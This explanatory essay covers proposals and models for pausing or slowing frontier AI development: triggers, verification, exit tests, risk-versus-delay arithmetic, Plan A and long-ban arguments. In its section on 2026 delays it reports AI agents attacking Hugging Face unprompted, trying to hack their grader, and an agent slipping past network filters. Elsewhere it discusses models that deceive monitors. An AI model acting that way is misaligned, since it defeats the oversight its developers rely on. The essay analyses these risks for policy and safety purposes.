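People who agree on a limited delay still have to decide what starts it, which work stops, how long it lasts, who checks compliance, and what ends it. A delay with no agreed ending can turn into a long one, and if nobody checks compliance, a company can announce a delay without slowing down.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the largest appeal of the year. The short statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI research. The signatories wanted the option to buy time later, not a delay now. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, added that the tools have to exist "before we need them". Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Zhao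 warned that slowing down works only if it is international and that doing it badly could make things worse. The signatures show wide support for being able to slow down, but not for any particular rule.

By the end of November, company leaders were proposing rules. Pachocki suggested that developers agree to limit how capable their models become until people can monitor them better, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, extended the idea to superintelligence in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. On the same day, Amodei outlined a federal law that would slow development in two ways, which UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes in detail.

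| Proposal | What starts the delay | What stops | Who checks | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | A company trains a much more capable model | Using that model to help build the next one | A government agency | 60 to 90 days, or longer if the agency decides |
| Amodei's safety thresholds | A model reaches a set level of ability without matching safety measures | Training or deploying it | Government or licensed testers | Adequate safety measures |
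| Pachocki's limits | A model reaches an agreed score | Making models more capable | Not specified | A monitoring milestone, not yet named |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | A model reaches a capability threshold | Going past the threshold | Not specified | Proof of adequate safeguards |

### What starts a delay

A delay can start on a fixed date, when a system reaches some level of ability, or when its estimated danger passes a limit. A date is easy to check but has little to do with danger, and danger is very hard to measure. Most of the 2026 proposals therefore start the delay at a level of ability.

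Pachocki would base his limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the *n* pieces of text that actually came next, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that always gave the right piece of text a one in eight chance would have a perplexity of 8, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. Developers can measure perplexity during training, so they could stop a run before the model was finished.

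Pachocki admits that companies' scores are hard to compare, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. One reason is that companies cut text into pieces of different lengths. If one company's pieces are twice as long as another's, two equally good models could score 16 and 4. Scoring every model per letter on the same secret text would solve this problem. He also accepts that perplexity doesn't measure what models gain from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, which is a more serious weakness. A company could stay under the limit and still make its model much better at planning or hacking. The limits would therefore also need tests of dangerous abilities, and Pachocki's proposal allows for other measurements.

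Any test for triggering the delay has to trigger it early. In the 18-month scenario Gan uses, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

### What stops and what continues

In August the AI Futures Project described four ways to slow the leading US companies. Gan tested a version of each under ten sets of assumptions about safety research, always starting from a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of AI.

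| Option | The AI Futures Project's example | Effect on the probability of catastrophe in Gan's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies stop improving frontier models and use all their computing power to serve customers | Falls by 21 to 68 points, if the freed computing power goes to safety research instead |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Falls by 15 to 71 points |
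| Lag on the models used for AI research | Nine months | From a rise of 12 points to a fall of 36 |
| Risk ceiling | At most 1% existential risk per company per month | From a rise of 24 points to a fall of 74 |

The first two options did well under every set of assumptions because they move computing power into safety research early, and what researchers learn then makes every later model less dangerous. The lag and the ceiling add much of their delay near the end, when the systems are already dangerous. If safety research achieves nothing, this delay only prolongs exposure to those systems. In that case, a lag long enough to use up a year of delay raises the probability of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points, while minimum shares raise it by 5.4. Late delay is better if stronger systems make safety research much easier, which Bostrom expects.

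Amodei's waiting period is a short version of the lag. By Gan's equations, waiting two or three months after each model is ready before using it for AI research would postpone the final system by about two and a half to three and a half months. A nine-month lag would postpone it by about seven and a half months. Gan gives neither figure. In September Amodei wanted an extra year or two for safety work, and the waiting period alone would provide only a fraction of that unless the agency extended it. Most of the extra time would have to come from his safety thresholds, which would cause a delay of no fixed length.

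Amodei's proposals and the minimum-shares option all let safety research continue. But safety and capability research often use the same people, models and methods, so a company can easily relabel one as the other. The AI Futures Project would count only published safety research towards the minimum share. Outsiders could then judge whether the work was really about safety, although rivals could also use any useful side effects of the research.

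### Who checks

Amodei wants federal law to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside each company. The law would take time to pass, and in his September essay he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet. He therefore wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

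Altman and Brockman rely on standards shared by the companies. Diario TI notes that they don't give governments a specific role, say who would verify the limits, or set a penalty for breaking them. OpenAI has promised to publish its perplexity scores over time, but it calculates them with its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, supports most of Amodei's plan but doubts the checks would have any force. A company determined to mislead could probably write a risk report that satisfied the law and revealed little. He points out that Anthropic itself prepared one safety framework for California's AI law and kept another as its real policy. He also says companies promised evaluators full employee-like access but gave them less, partly to protect trade secrets.

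These problems are worse for some rules than for others. An inspector can see fairly directly whether a company is running a large training job. Checking that a quarter of its computing power goes to safety research is harder, because someone has to classify the work. A risk ceiling targets danger most directly, but it is the hardest rule to enforce because it depends most on assessors' judgement. They would have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, and the company would know far more about the system than they did.

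### What ends it

Amodei's waiting period ends after a set number of days, regardless of what anyone has learned. Pachocki's limit ends when researchers reach a milestone, but he hasn't said what the milestone is, where the first limit should be or when it would take effect.

An exit test could be specific. Outside researchers might train 50 models to pursue hidden goals, mix them with ordinary ones, and let the company resume once its monitoring tools flagged all 50 and few of the ordinary ones. Even with a perfect score, the tools might still miss up to about 6 percent of such models, at 95 percent confidence. Goals that researchers plant may also be easier to find than ones that arise by accident. The test would still be much better than a promise to resume when the company feels ready, because everyone could see whether the company had passed.

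According to NDTV Profit, Altman and Brockman would set the first threshold by whether people can still monitor what models are doing. They want later thresholds to rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They argue that even a perfectly aligned superintelligence might escape human control if it were far beyond anyone's understanding. On this view, a laboratory could solve alignment and still have to wait. Society would have to decide how much smarter than people AI should be, and no technical test could answer that question. A delay that depended on the answer might last a few months at the first threshold and decades at a later one.

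### The delays of 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work during the year. OpenAI did so after a swarm of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. According to Amodei, nobody had asked the agents to do this, and they also tried to hack the system grading them. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the training it uses to prepare its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28.

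About three weeks after that run began, on September 20, an agent in training got past OpenAI's network filters and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools, until it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Only OpenAI could judge whether it had met that exit condition. In their November statement, Altman and Brockman gave the September pause one sentence, in which they mentioned its "real competitive cost" but no safety result, according to NDTV Profit. The September escape suggests that whatever OpenAI fixed in August was not enough, though things might have gone worse without the pause.

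Anthropic, by contrast, delayed training its next model because it wanted to hold itself to a higher standard of security and alignment, Amodei said. No incident prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company moved pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei acknowledges they will make up for some of the lost time. The company also kept releasing products, including two updated models on November 9.

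A six-week delay is more significant in this industry than it sounds. Amodei said that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a six-week delay holds back as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025.

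Anthropic is also using the time to move engineers from capability work to safety, security and compliance. It has moved dozens and is moving more than 100 others, UA.News reports. It has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers. These steps show effort, and the security work should make the models harder to steal, but they don't show how much less likely the next model is to be misaligned. Anthropic would have little evidence of that before January anyway.

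Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the run's original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic told investors in October that it was delaying the run by more than a month, before Amodei presented the delay as a safety measure. As Tech Trenches concedes, the earlier disclosure makes the delay more likely to be real, because a false statement in a share prospectus can have legal consequences. But investors don't check whether the extra weeks made the model safer, and Anthropic alone decides when to restart.

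### Capping both danger and delay

A government might want to promise that the danger in any month will stay below a ceiling and that the delay will stay below a limit. The limit on delay is partly a response to rivals. The AI Futures Project thinks the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. In *Risk Ceilings*, Gan shows that a government may be unable to keep both promises.

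Gan's deadline allows no advance to arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed, so the 18-month scenario can take at most 30 months. The ceiling on the danger rate is 0.0492 a month for three companies together. A monthly rate of λ gives a probability of 1 − e^(−λ) over a month, so the chance of catastrophe at the ceiling is 4.8 percent. Without any safety research, operating the final system would alone create a rate of 2.82 a month, which means a 94 percent chance of catastrophe in the first month. This rate is 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it 5.8 times to reach the ceiling.

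With all the developer's computing power in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at the safety productivity that Gan assumes. The work therefore takes at least 17.2 months, which fits within 30. If the true productivity is a fraction *a* of the assumed one, both promises require

17.2 / *a* ≤ 30,

so *a* has to be at least 0.57. If research is only half as productive as assumed, it needs more than 34 months, and no schedule can keep the danger below the ceiling without breaking the deadline. Reordering the work or adding pauses cannot help, because the calculation already devotes everything to safety.

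It is also too generous, since a company that does nothing but safety research never builds the final system. Gan's solution is for the developer to put all its computing power into safety research for 12 months and then follow the original path of development. At the growth rate Gan assumes, the developer then has four times as much computing power. It can therefore advance as fast as it would have at full speed while using an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and keep the rest on safety research.

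| Share of computing power | Capability research | Safety research | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed, months 0 to 18 | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| Learning first, months 0 to 12 | None | 100% | None |
| Repeating the path, months 12 to 30 | 12.5% | 87.5% | None |

Each advance arrives exactly a year late, which the deadline allows. The plan also deals with the overhang, because the computing power that accumulates during the pause goes into safety work instead of faster capability research. This works only if a rule limits capability research for the 18 months after the pause. If the rule covered only the learning year, the developer could use the extra computing power to catch up.

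Both promises hold as long as *a* is at least 0.69. At 0.69, the plan's total probability of catastrophe is 8 percent. If research is as productive as Gan assumes, the total is 2 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. If the monthly ceiling were the only limit, a world that stayed exactly at it for 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, so a government that cares about the total should limit that too.

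Over five years, customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have got from AI services. This average is misleading because they get nothing for the first two and a half years. A company with no sales for that long could hardly pay its staff, let alone quadruple its computing power every year as the plan requires. A government could pay for the growth, but then the cost would fall on taxpayers as well as customers.

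A version with a smaller five-year loss is possible if the government is sure that research is at least as productive as Gan assumes. The developer learns for seven and a half months, then devotes 21 percent of its computing power to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. The five-year loss is 4.1 percent, though the loss over the first two years is still about half. The probability of catastrophe is 8 percent.

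### A rule built on an unmeasured number

Nobody has measured safety productivity. Gan's figure, that a month of ordinary safety work removes 8.3 percent of the danger from every later model, rests on a guess about what a year's pause would achieve. If the true figure is half that, the two promises conflict. They are easier to keep if the danger at full speed is below 75 percent. For example, if it is 25 percent and the ceiling stays the same, the lowest workable productivity by Gan's first calculation falls from 57 percent of the assumed value to about 35 percent.

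The plan also assumes that what researchers learn from weak systems will still protect people from strong ones. If half of that knowledge stops being useful by the end, the plan needs research to be more productive than Gan assumes. A later pause may then be better than an early one. If stronger systems also make research three times as productive, a 12-month pause does the most good when it starts about nine months into the scenario, though this only lowers the probability of catastrophe from 30 percent to 27 percent.

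Because the number is unknown, whoever writes the rule has to decide whether to limit the delay or the danger if research is less productive than expected. A fixed pause or a minimum share of computing power keeps to the planned schedule but may leave the danger higher than expected, while a ceiling on danger may lengthen the delay. In Gan's scenario, meeting the ceiling requires a delay of 12 months if research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Someone who supports a ceiling because she expects a one-year delay should therefore consider whether she would still support it in the fourth year.

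Experiments could narrow the range before a government commits itself. Researchers could repeat the test with 50 planted models every three months on a new set, and then on a more capable model. If the monitoring tools missed 20 of them at first, 14 after three months and 10 after six, that would be some evidence of how fast this kind of research reduces this kind of failure. If the tools then missed 30 in the more capable model, the gains would not be carrying over. Either result would be a better basis for a rule than a guess, though it would not measure the productivity of all safety research.

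### Signs that a delay is failing

The clearest warning sign is that nobody can say what would end the delay. The people in charge can then end it early if it becomes expensive, or extend it indefinitely if caution becomes popular. Anthropic's delay is at risk of ending early because the company judges its own progress. Anthropic could easily reduce this concern by publishing in advance the results it expects to see by January and letting its outside evaluators report whether it got them.

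If a system fails a test and the developer waits until the problem is fixed, the rule is working as intended. But if the developer extends the delay two or three times and researchers have no new results, either they aren't doing the work or the work isn't lowering the risk. In both cases, more time spent the same way is unlikely to help. A sensible rule would therefore require new evidence or a changed research plan before each extension.

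Safety researchers may also lack the resources to use the extra time. A hundred new researchers with hardly any computing power would get little done, so announcing new staff is not enough. A company could also report each month what share of its computing power went to safety work. Even a large increase in that share would not guarantee fast progress. In Gan's model, raising it from 5 to 100 percent makes researchers learn only 2.7 times as fast.

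The most tempting way to evade a delay is to continue the restricted work under another name. Since November, Anthropic has had a rule against using a new frontier model for capability research in the first 14 days after training it. The rule exempts safety, security and compliance work, and Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides which work qualifies. A developer that has postponed a large training run could similarly shift its effort to smaller experiments or to improving how its existing models reason.

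Inspectors can measure how fast the company's models are improving, even if they can never classify every project. METR estimated Anthropic's pace from internal data and staff interviews before the delay began. If METR repeats the estimate in the spring and finds that the company is still advancing as fast as before, the delay will have done little more than postpone one training run.

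## When a long delay is the better choice

Every rule for a limited delay assumes that a few years of safety work will achieve something, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't believe it will. They think a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone, and that learning to build a safe one will take far longer than any company has offered to wait. Both would still think it a great tragedy if nobody ever built superintelligence, and Yudkowsky spent several years trying to bring it about as fast as possible before he decided that safety would not come automatically.

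### Why they expect everyone to die

Developers train an AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers score well, and whatever goals it ends up with are a by-product. Human evolution is the usual comparison. Natural selection favoured people who had more children, yet their descendants invented contraception. A system with odd goals does limited harm while it is weak, but if it can outthink everyone, it can take the energy and materials it wants, and people are an obstacle to that.

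Engineers normally fix such problems by trial and error. Yudkowsky argues that this won't work here, because researchers can learn only from the failures of systems too weak to kill them, and the resulting methods must then work the first time on a system strong enough to do so. Suppose that 20 important things change between the weak systems and the strong one, and that researchers foresee and deal with 15 of them. If each of the other five has a 50 percent chance of defeating the safety methods, the methods hold only 3 percent of the time. If each has a 5 percent chance, they hold 77 percent of the time. (All these numbers are invented.)

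Critics mostly accept that there will be a first try, but they dispute how much it will differ from earlier tests on weaker systems. A parachute tested with sandbags usually works for a person too. Some critics also expect several years in which AI is about as capable as people, which would give researchers better systems to study and a lot of help. The parachute comparison fails if the system is deceptive, because it may behave well only because it is being tested. The first-try argument therefore shows that success on weak systems doesn't prove safety, but it doesn't by itself justify near certainty of failure.

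If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, though, launching sooner would save far fewer lives. In the earlier example, where a launch had an 80 percent chance of success, a year's delay would lead to about 35 million deaths. With a 1 percent chance of success, the same calculation gives about 430,000. Lowering the risk by one percentage point would save 82 million people in expectation.

### Their plan for the interval

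Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to enforce a global ban on building superintelligence. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and where Soares is president, drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computation anyone may use to train an AI system. Inspectors would track AI chips and check what their owners use them for. The treaty would also outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. People could keep using existing AI. The ban would last until developers could proceed safely, which might take decades.

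During a long delay, ordinary medicine and narrower AI would continue to improve, and the dying could have their brains preserved. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend brain preservation to people who would risk everyone's life for a chance at personal immortality, because they think it offers better odds than a rogue superintelligence. Few people have signed up for it, so at present it does little to reduce the harm of a delay.

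The most unusual part of the plan is to make people cleverer. According to Bostrom, the plan includes a proposal to create a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide the world through the transition. This would be slow, because a child born in 2028 would not turn 25 until 2053, and at the present rate more than 1.6 billion people will die before then. Enhancing adults might be quicker, but nobody knows how to do it.

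### Which premise divides them from Bostrom

Bostrom answers that people will also die during a delay. With the rising death rate used earlier, about a quarter of the people now alive will die within 24 years and half within 40. He notes that Yudkowsky and Soares consider building superintelligence far worse than a death sentence for all humanity, and adds in a footnote that only 16 percent of American death sentences lead to an execution.

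The next table shows the wait that maximises the average remaining life of people alive today, calculated with the formula from Bostrom's basic model and that rising death rate.

| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No wait | 8 years | 4 years |
| 50% | 7.5 years | 15 years | 5.4 years |
| 99% | 34 years | 20 years | 6.3 years |

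If research halves the risk every year, someone who puts today's risk at 99 percent should wait about six years, and someone who puts it at 20 percent should wait about four. If research removes only 1 percent of the risk each year, the first person should wait 34 years and the second should not wait. The best wait therefore depends first on how fast safety research lowers the risk, and the starting risk makes a large difference only if progress is slow. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that the risk is extreme and that present methods will barely lower it.

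Bostrom's model favours a very long delay on those premises, even for someone who cares nothing for future generations. He notes that if the risk is extremely high and safety work achieves almost nothing, the best course is never to launch. Enhancement could make an eventual launch worthwhile. Suppose the risk stays at 99 percent for 25 years, until the new researchers start work, and then falls by a fifth each year. The best wait would be 35 years. The average person now alive would then have a 52 percent chance of living to see the launch and surviving it, compared with 1 percent if the launch were today.

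A reader who is unsure can weigh this possibility against a milder one, in which the risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. In the milder case, the best wait is eight years. If there were no way to find out sooner which possibility is real, these figures would favor the 35-year wait for anyone who thinks the bleak one has more than about a one in three chance of being true. But eight years of research would probably provide some evidence, so it would make sense to begin with a delay that governments could extend.

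### When later years are worth more than earlier ones

Most research has diminishing returns, because people try the best ideas first. If the value of a pause grows with the logarithm of its length, extending it from six months to a year is worth as much as extending it from ten years to twenty, and is much easier to arrange. That is a good argument for concentrating on short pauses.

The case against a long delay can fail when a good outcome requires people to solve every one of several problems. They might have to align the system, stop a small group from seizing power with it, prevent a war over it, and decide what it should be used for. Suppose people have a 50 percent chance of solving each problem today, every ten years of work halves the chance of failure on each, and success on one doesn't affect the others.

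| Years of work | Chance of success with one problem | With four problems | With ten problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 75% | 32% | 6% |
| 20 | 88% | 59% | 26% |
| 30 | 94% | 77% | 52% |
| 40 | 97% | 88% | 73% |
| Best wait for people now alive | 17 years | 28 years | 37 years |

More time on any single problem has diminishing returns. But with four problems, the second decade of a pause raises the chance of success slightly more than the first, and with ten, the third decade raises it the most. A government that judged a ten-problem pause by its first decade might reasonably conclude that it had achieved very little, and end it just before the most productive years.

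The pattern depends heavily on the problems being separate. One discovery might solve several, and a reliable AI system could help with the rest. The returns would then look more like those in the first column. Partial success may also be worth having. If humanity could recover from failing at two of the ten problems, it wouldn't need to wait for solutions to all of them.

Returns can also rise because the people doing the work change. Each generation of enhanced researchers might be faster than the last, and governments might learn to make better decisions about dangerous technology. Even a small improvement could matter a great deal if it were enough for governments to recognise a bad plan and refuse it. But thirty years could also bring worse leaders, a major war or a public that has forgotten why the ban exists. A case for delay based on better institutions, like one based on better science,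 needs evidence of improvement during the delay.

### Plan A, a slowdown of about ten years

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, takes a middle position. It describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to hold superintelligence back from 2030 to 2040. It calls this course Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Ten years would be a long delay by most standards, but a short one compared with waiting for a new generation to grow up. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes the stages in detail.

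| Years | What happens under Plan A |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The two governments make a deal, declare their AI chips and halt new training. Existing systems keep running. |
| 2030–2035 | Training resumes slowly and in the open, until AI matches top human experts in every field. |
| 2035–2040 | Developers stop raising capability. Closely guarded AI systems work on alignment, checked by systems from other companies and countries. |
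| 2040 | Regulators loosen the limits, and a careful build-up to superintelligence begins. |

Each country would regulate its own companies and inspect the other's data centres. Companies would publish nearly all their research so outsiders could spot dangerous methods. To deal with the overhang, each side would build new data centres where its rival could destroy them without killing many people. American ones might be in Mongolia, for example, and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, much of the computing power added since 2029 would be destroyed, so the new race would be no faster than the original one.

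In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the group, argues that a pause of a few months is too short. A misaligned system may hide its failures, so developers cannot simply fix each problem as it appears. They may also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and restart training with a different design. He doubts that human researchers alone could finish in ten years, but thinks a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each working a hundred times as fast as a person, plausibly could in a few years. The plan allows the pause to continue past the hoped-for date of 2040 for as long as alignment remains unsolved.

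Lifland, one of the six authors, estimates that the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI would be 72 percent under Plan A, 25 percent if companies race, and 40 percent if the leading company spends some of its lead on safety. Hamamoto reports that the authors' individual estimates for Plan A range from 70 to 81 percent. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the chance of total catastrophe under the plan was about 15 percent. Greenblatt (2025), another of the authors, had earlier estimated a 7 percent risk of AI takeover with a ten-year slowdown and a 75 percent risk if developers made almost no effort. These figures are all guesses, and they don't all refer to the same event or to an equally competent government. By these estimates, a decade would greatly reduce the risk but not make it small.

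By Lifland's figures, Plan A is clearly worth the ten-year delay, even for someone who counts only people alive today. About 9 percent of them would die during the delay. So if a takeover killed everyone, the average person would have a 66 percent chance of living to see superintelligence and surviving it under Plan A, compared with 25 percent in a race. Someone more optimistic about takeover risk could still prefer the race. If Plan A left a 10 percent risk of takeover, racing would be better for people alive today as long as its own risk was below about 18 percent.

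Fewer people would die during the decade if AI at the level of top human experts cured diseases in the 2030s, as the plan's supporters expect. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, hopes for a cancer cure by 2035. He thinks that once people have put AI they know to be aligned in charge of nuclear weapons and similar dangers, they could wait until 2100 for superintelligence if that AI advised it. One reason he gives is that medicine would probably have cured ageing by then.

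### Objections to Plan A

The scenario includes economic growth of about 50 percent in 2032 alone. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Hamamoto quotes, doubts that this is realistic. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, agrees that the growth forecast is too optimistic but thinks the plan would survive much smaller economic effects. He is probably right about the safety case, but we would lose more by delaying if AI short of superintelligence brings ordinary progress instead of a boom.

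Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the deal has no decision procedures. This is a serious gap, because if American regulators thought a system was safe enough to improve and Chinese regulators didn't, they would need a way to settle the dispute, and each side would have commercial and military reasons to prefer its own answer. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that a government that really believed superintelligence was close would probably take over the companies.

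Secret projects are another worry. Alexander says inspectors could find about 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that the group expects a project using the rest to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Somebody with a new design that needs far less computing power might get there sooner. In the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan replied that such sudden leaps are rare. That is true, but one is more likely to happen during a ban that lasts for decades than during a short one.

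Alexander thinks the biggest danger of going too slowly is that the deal will collapse. Nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted for decades before Russia suspended the last of them in 2023, while the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme lasted barely two years. If a deal has a 5 percent chance of failing each year, it has a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years and a 21 percent chance of lasting thirty.

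The authors give this as their main reason for preferring Plan A to an indefinite shutdown (Plan S). If governments froze AI at its present level, researchers would have only weak systems to study, and if the freeze collapsed, the race would restart with less safety progress. They admit that Plan S might still be better, and that officials would be less likely to get its simpler rules wrong. Supporters of a shutdown can reply that governments able to hold a ban for thirty years could then choose a slow, open build-up. The choice depends on how long the deal would last and how much researchers can learn without stronger systems.

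Either way, the plan is unlikely to happen. According to Hamamoto, its authors give it a 3 to 15 percent chance and consider a race most likely, at 25 to 50 percent. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that it is still good to recommend what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen. That is a reasonable defence of describing the ideal plan, but a government that cannot get a deal with China needs a different one.

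### Prohibition until science and the public agree

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence at least until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. More than 100,000 people had signed within a few months.

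The statement sets no date, so how long the ban would last depends largely on what scientists would accept. In the example with a 50 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the risk reaches 5 percent after 22 years and 1 percent after 37. If scientists insisted on 1 percent, the ban would last more than twice as long as the 15 years that are best for people now alive. If the risk is much lower than that today, or research is much faster, the same ban could end within a few years. Scientists might also keep disagreeing for reasons unrelated to the risk, so a law would have to specify whose agreement counts and how to measure it.

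The institute also commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults. It found that 64 percent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. Only 5 percent supported fast development without regulation. The result shows that the industry's present course has very little support. But the institute was campaigning for a ban, and the 64 percent combines people who want to wait with people who never want superintelligence to exist. We also can't tell from the survey how many would still support a ban that lasted thirty years and postponed a cure for their own illness.

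### Häggström's case against Bostrom

The demand for public support resembles the majority consent that Häggström asks for. Häggström also thinks that leaving future generations out of Bostrom's paper gives Bostrom an excuse in advance. When the results alarm people, Bostrom can say that they only show where one moral view leads and aren't his recommendations. Häggström replies that a researcher is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, especially when superintelligence might arrive before the rest of the analysis.

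In a preface to the online version, Bostrom warns that other important factors would affect the best date all things considered, and says that the analysis for future generations might never get done. So he did not hide the limits of his paper. But the warning strengthens Häggström's complaint about priorities, because a politician is more likely to remember a recommended number of years than a preface.

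He also complains, much as Kulveit does, that Bostrom mostly ignores what people want besides a long and healthy life. He suspects that most ordinary people would refuse even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000, and would find the question absurd. Their answers might change if they were old or ill. But people accept risky surgery more readily for themselves than for their children, and a launch would put their children at risk too.

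Häggström's critique shows that Bostrom's arithmetic covers less than a government has to consider, not that the arithmetic is wrong. In the example with a 50 percent risk falling by a tenth each year, a government that counted only the lifespans of people now alive would wait about 15 years, and one that considered only humanity's survival would wait about 38. Someone who accepts Häggström's complaints should therefore want a long delay, well into that range.

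### A checklist for a long delay

Five conditions favour waiting a decade or more, but they don't all have to hold. Very high risk with slow progress is enough even for someone who counts only people alive today, and a large concern for future people can be enough when the risk is moderate. Enforcement is the one condition that is always required, because a long delay isn't possible without it.

1. The risk today is high. Researchers could look for this by predicting how each new model will behave when it believes nobody is watching, and then checking with tests it cannot recognise. If their predictions keep failing in dangerous ways, or safety methods that worked on one model keep failing on the next, the risk of applying those methods to a superintelligence is high. A long run of correct predictions across large jumps in capability would be evidence against it.

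2. Safety progress is steady but slow. Outside researchers could check this by repeating the test with planted hidden goals every year. Suppose that the best monitoring tools miss 40 models out of 100, then 37, then 34, then 31. If the tools do as well on stronger models, time is helping and there is a lot of it still to use. If the number of misses halves every year, a few years will probably do. If it stays at 40, more of the same research is pointless, and a long delay makes sense only if something else is likely to change, such as the researchers or the way developers build AI.

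3. People give future generations a lot of weight. Polls that merely ask whether extinction would be bad cannot show this. A better survey would describe the sacrifice. It could ask people to choose between a launch in nine years, with an 81 percent chance that humanity survives, and one in 38 years, with a 95 percent chance, and tell them their own odds of living to see each. The condition holds if large majorities in many countries choose the later date, including a good share of people over 65.

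4. Governments can enforce the delay for as long as it is meant to last. Inspectors should be able to account for nearly all AI chips and to find undeclared data centres that their own governments have set up to test them. The agreement should also have survived at least one serious quarrel between its members. The computing power needed to train a dangerous system has to stay high as well. If it halves every year, a project with 1 percent of the chips can do in under seven years what now takes all of them.

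5. Fewer people are dying of other causes. The total number of deaths is a poor guide, because it will rise as the population ages. The figure to watch is the death rate at a given age. In rich countries it has typically fallen by 1 or 2 percent a year. If the rate for 70-year-olds began to fall by 5 percent a year, or a large trial showed that a drug against ageing reduced deaths from all causes, waiting would cost much less. The improvement would have to reach poor countries too, since most of the people who would die during a long delay live there.
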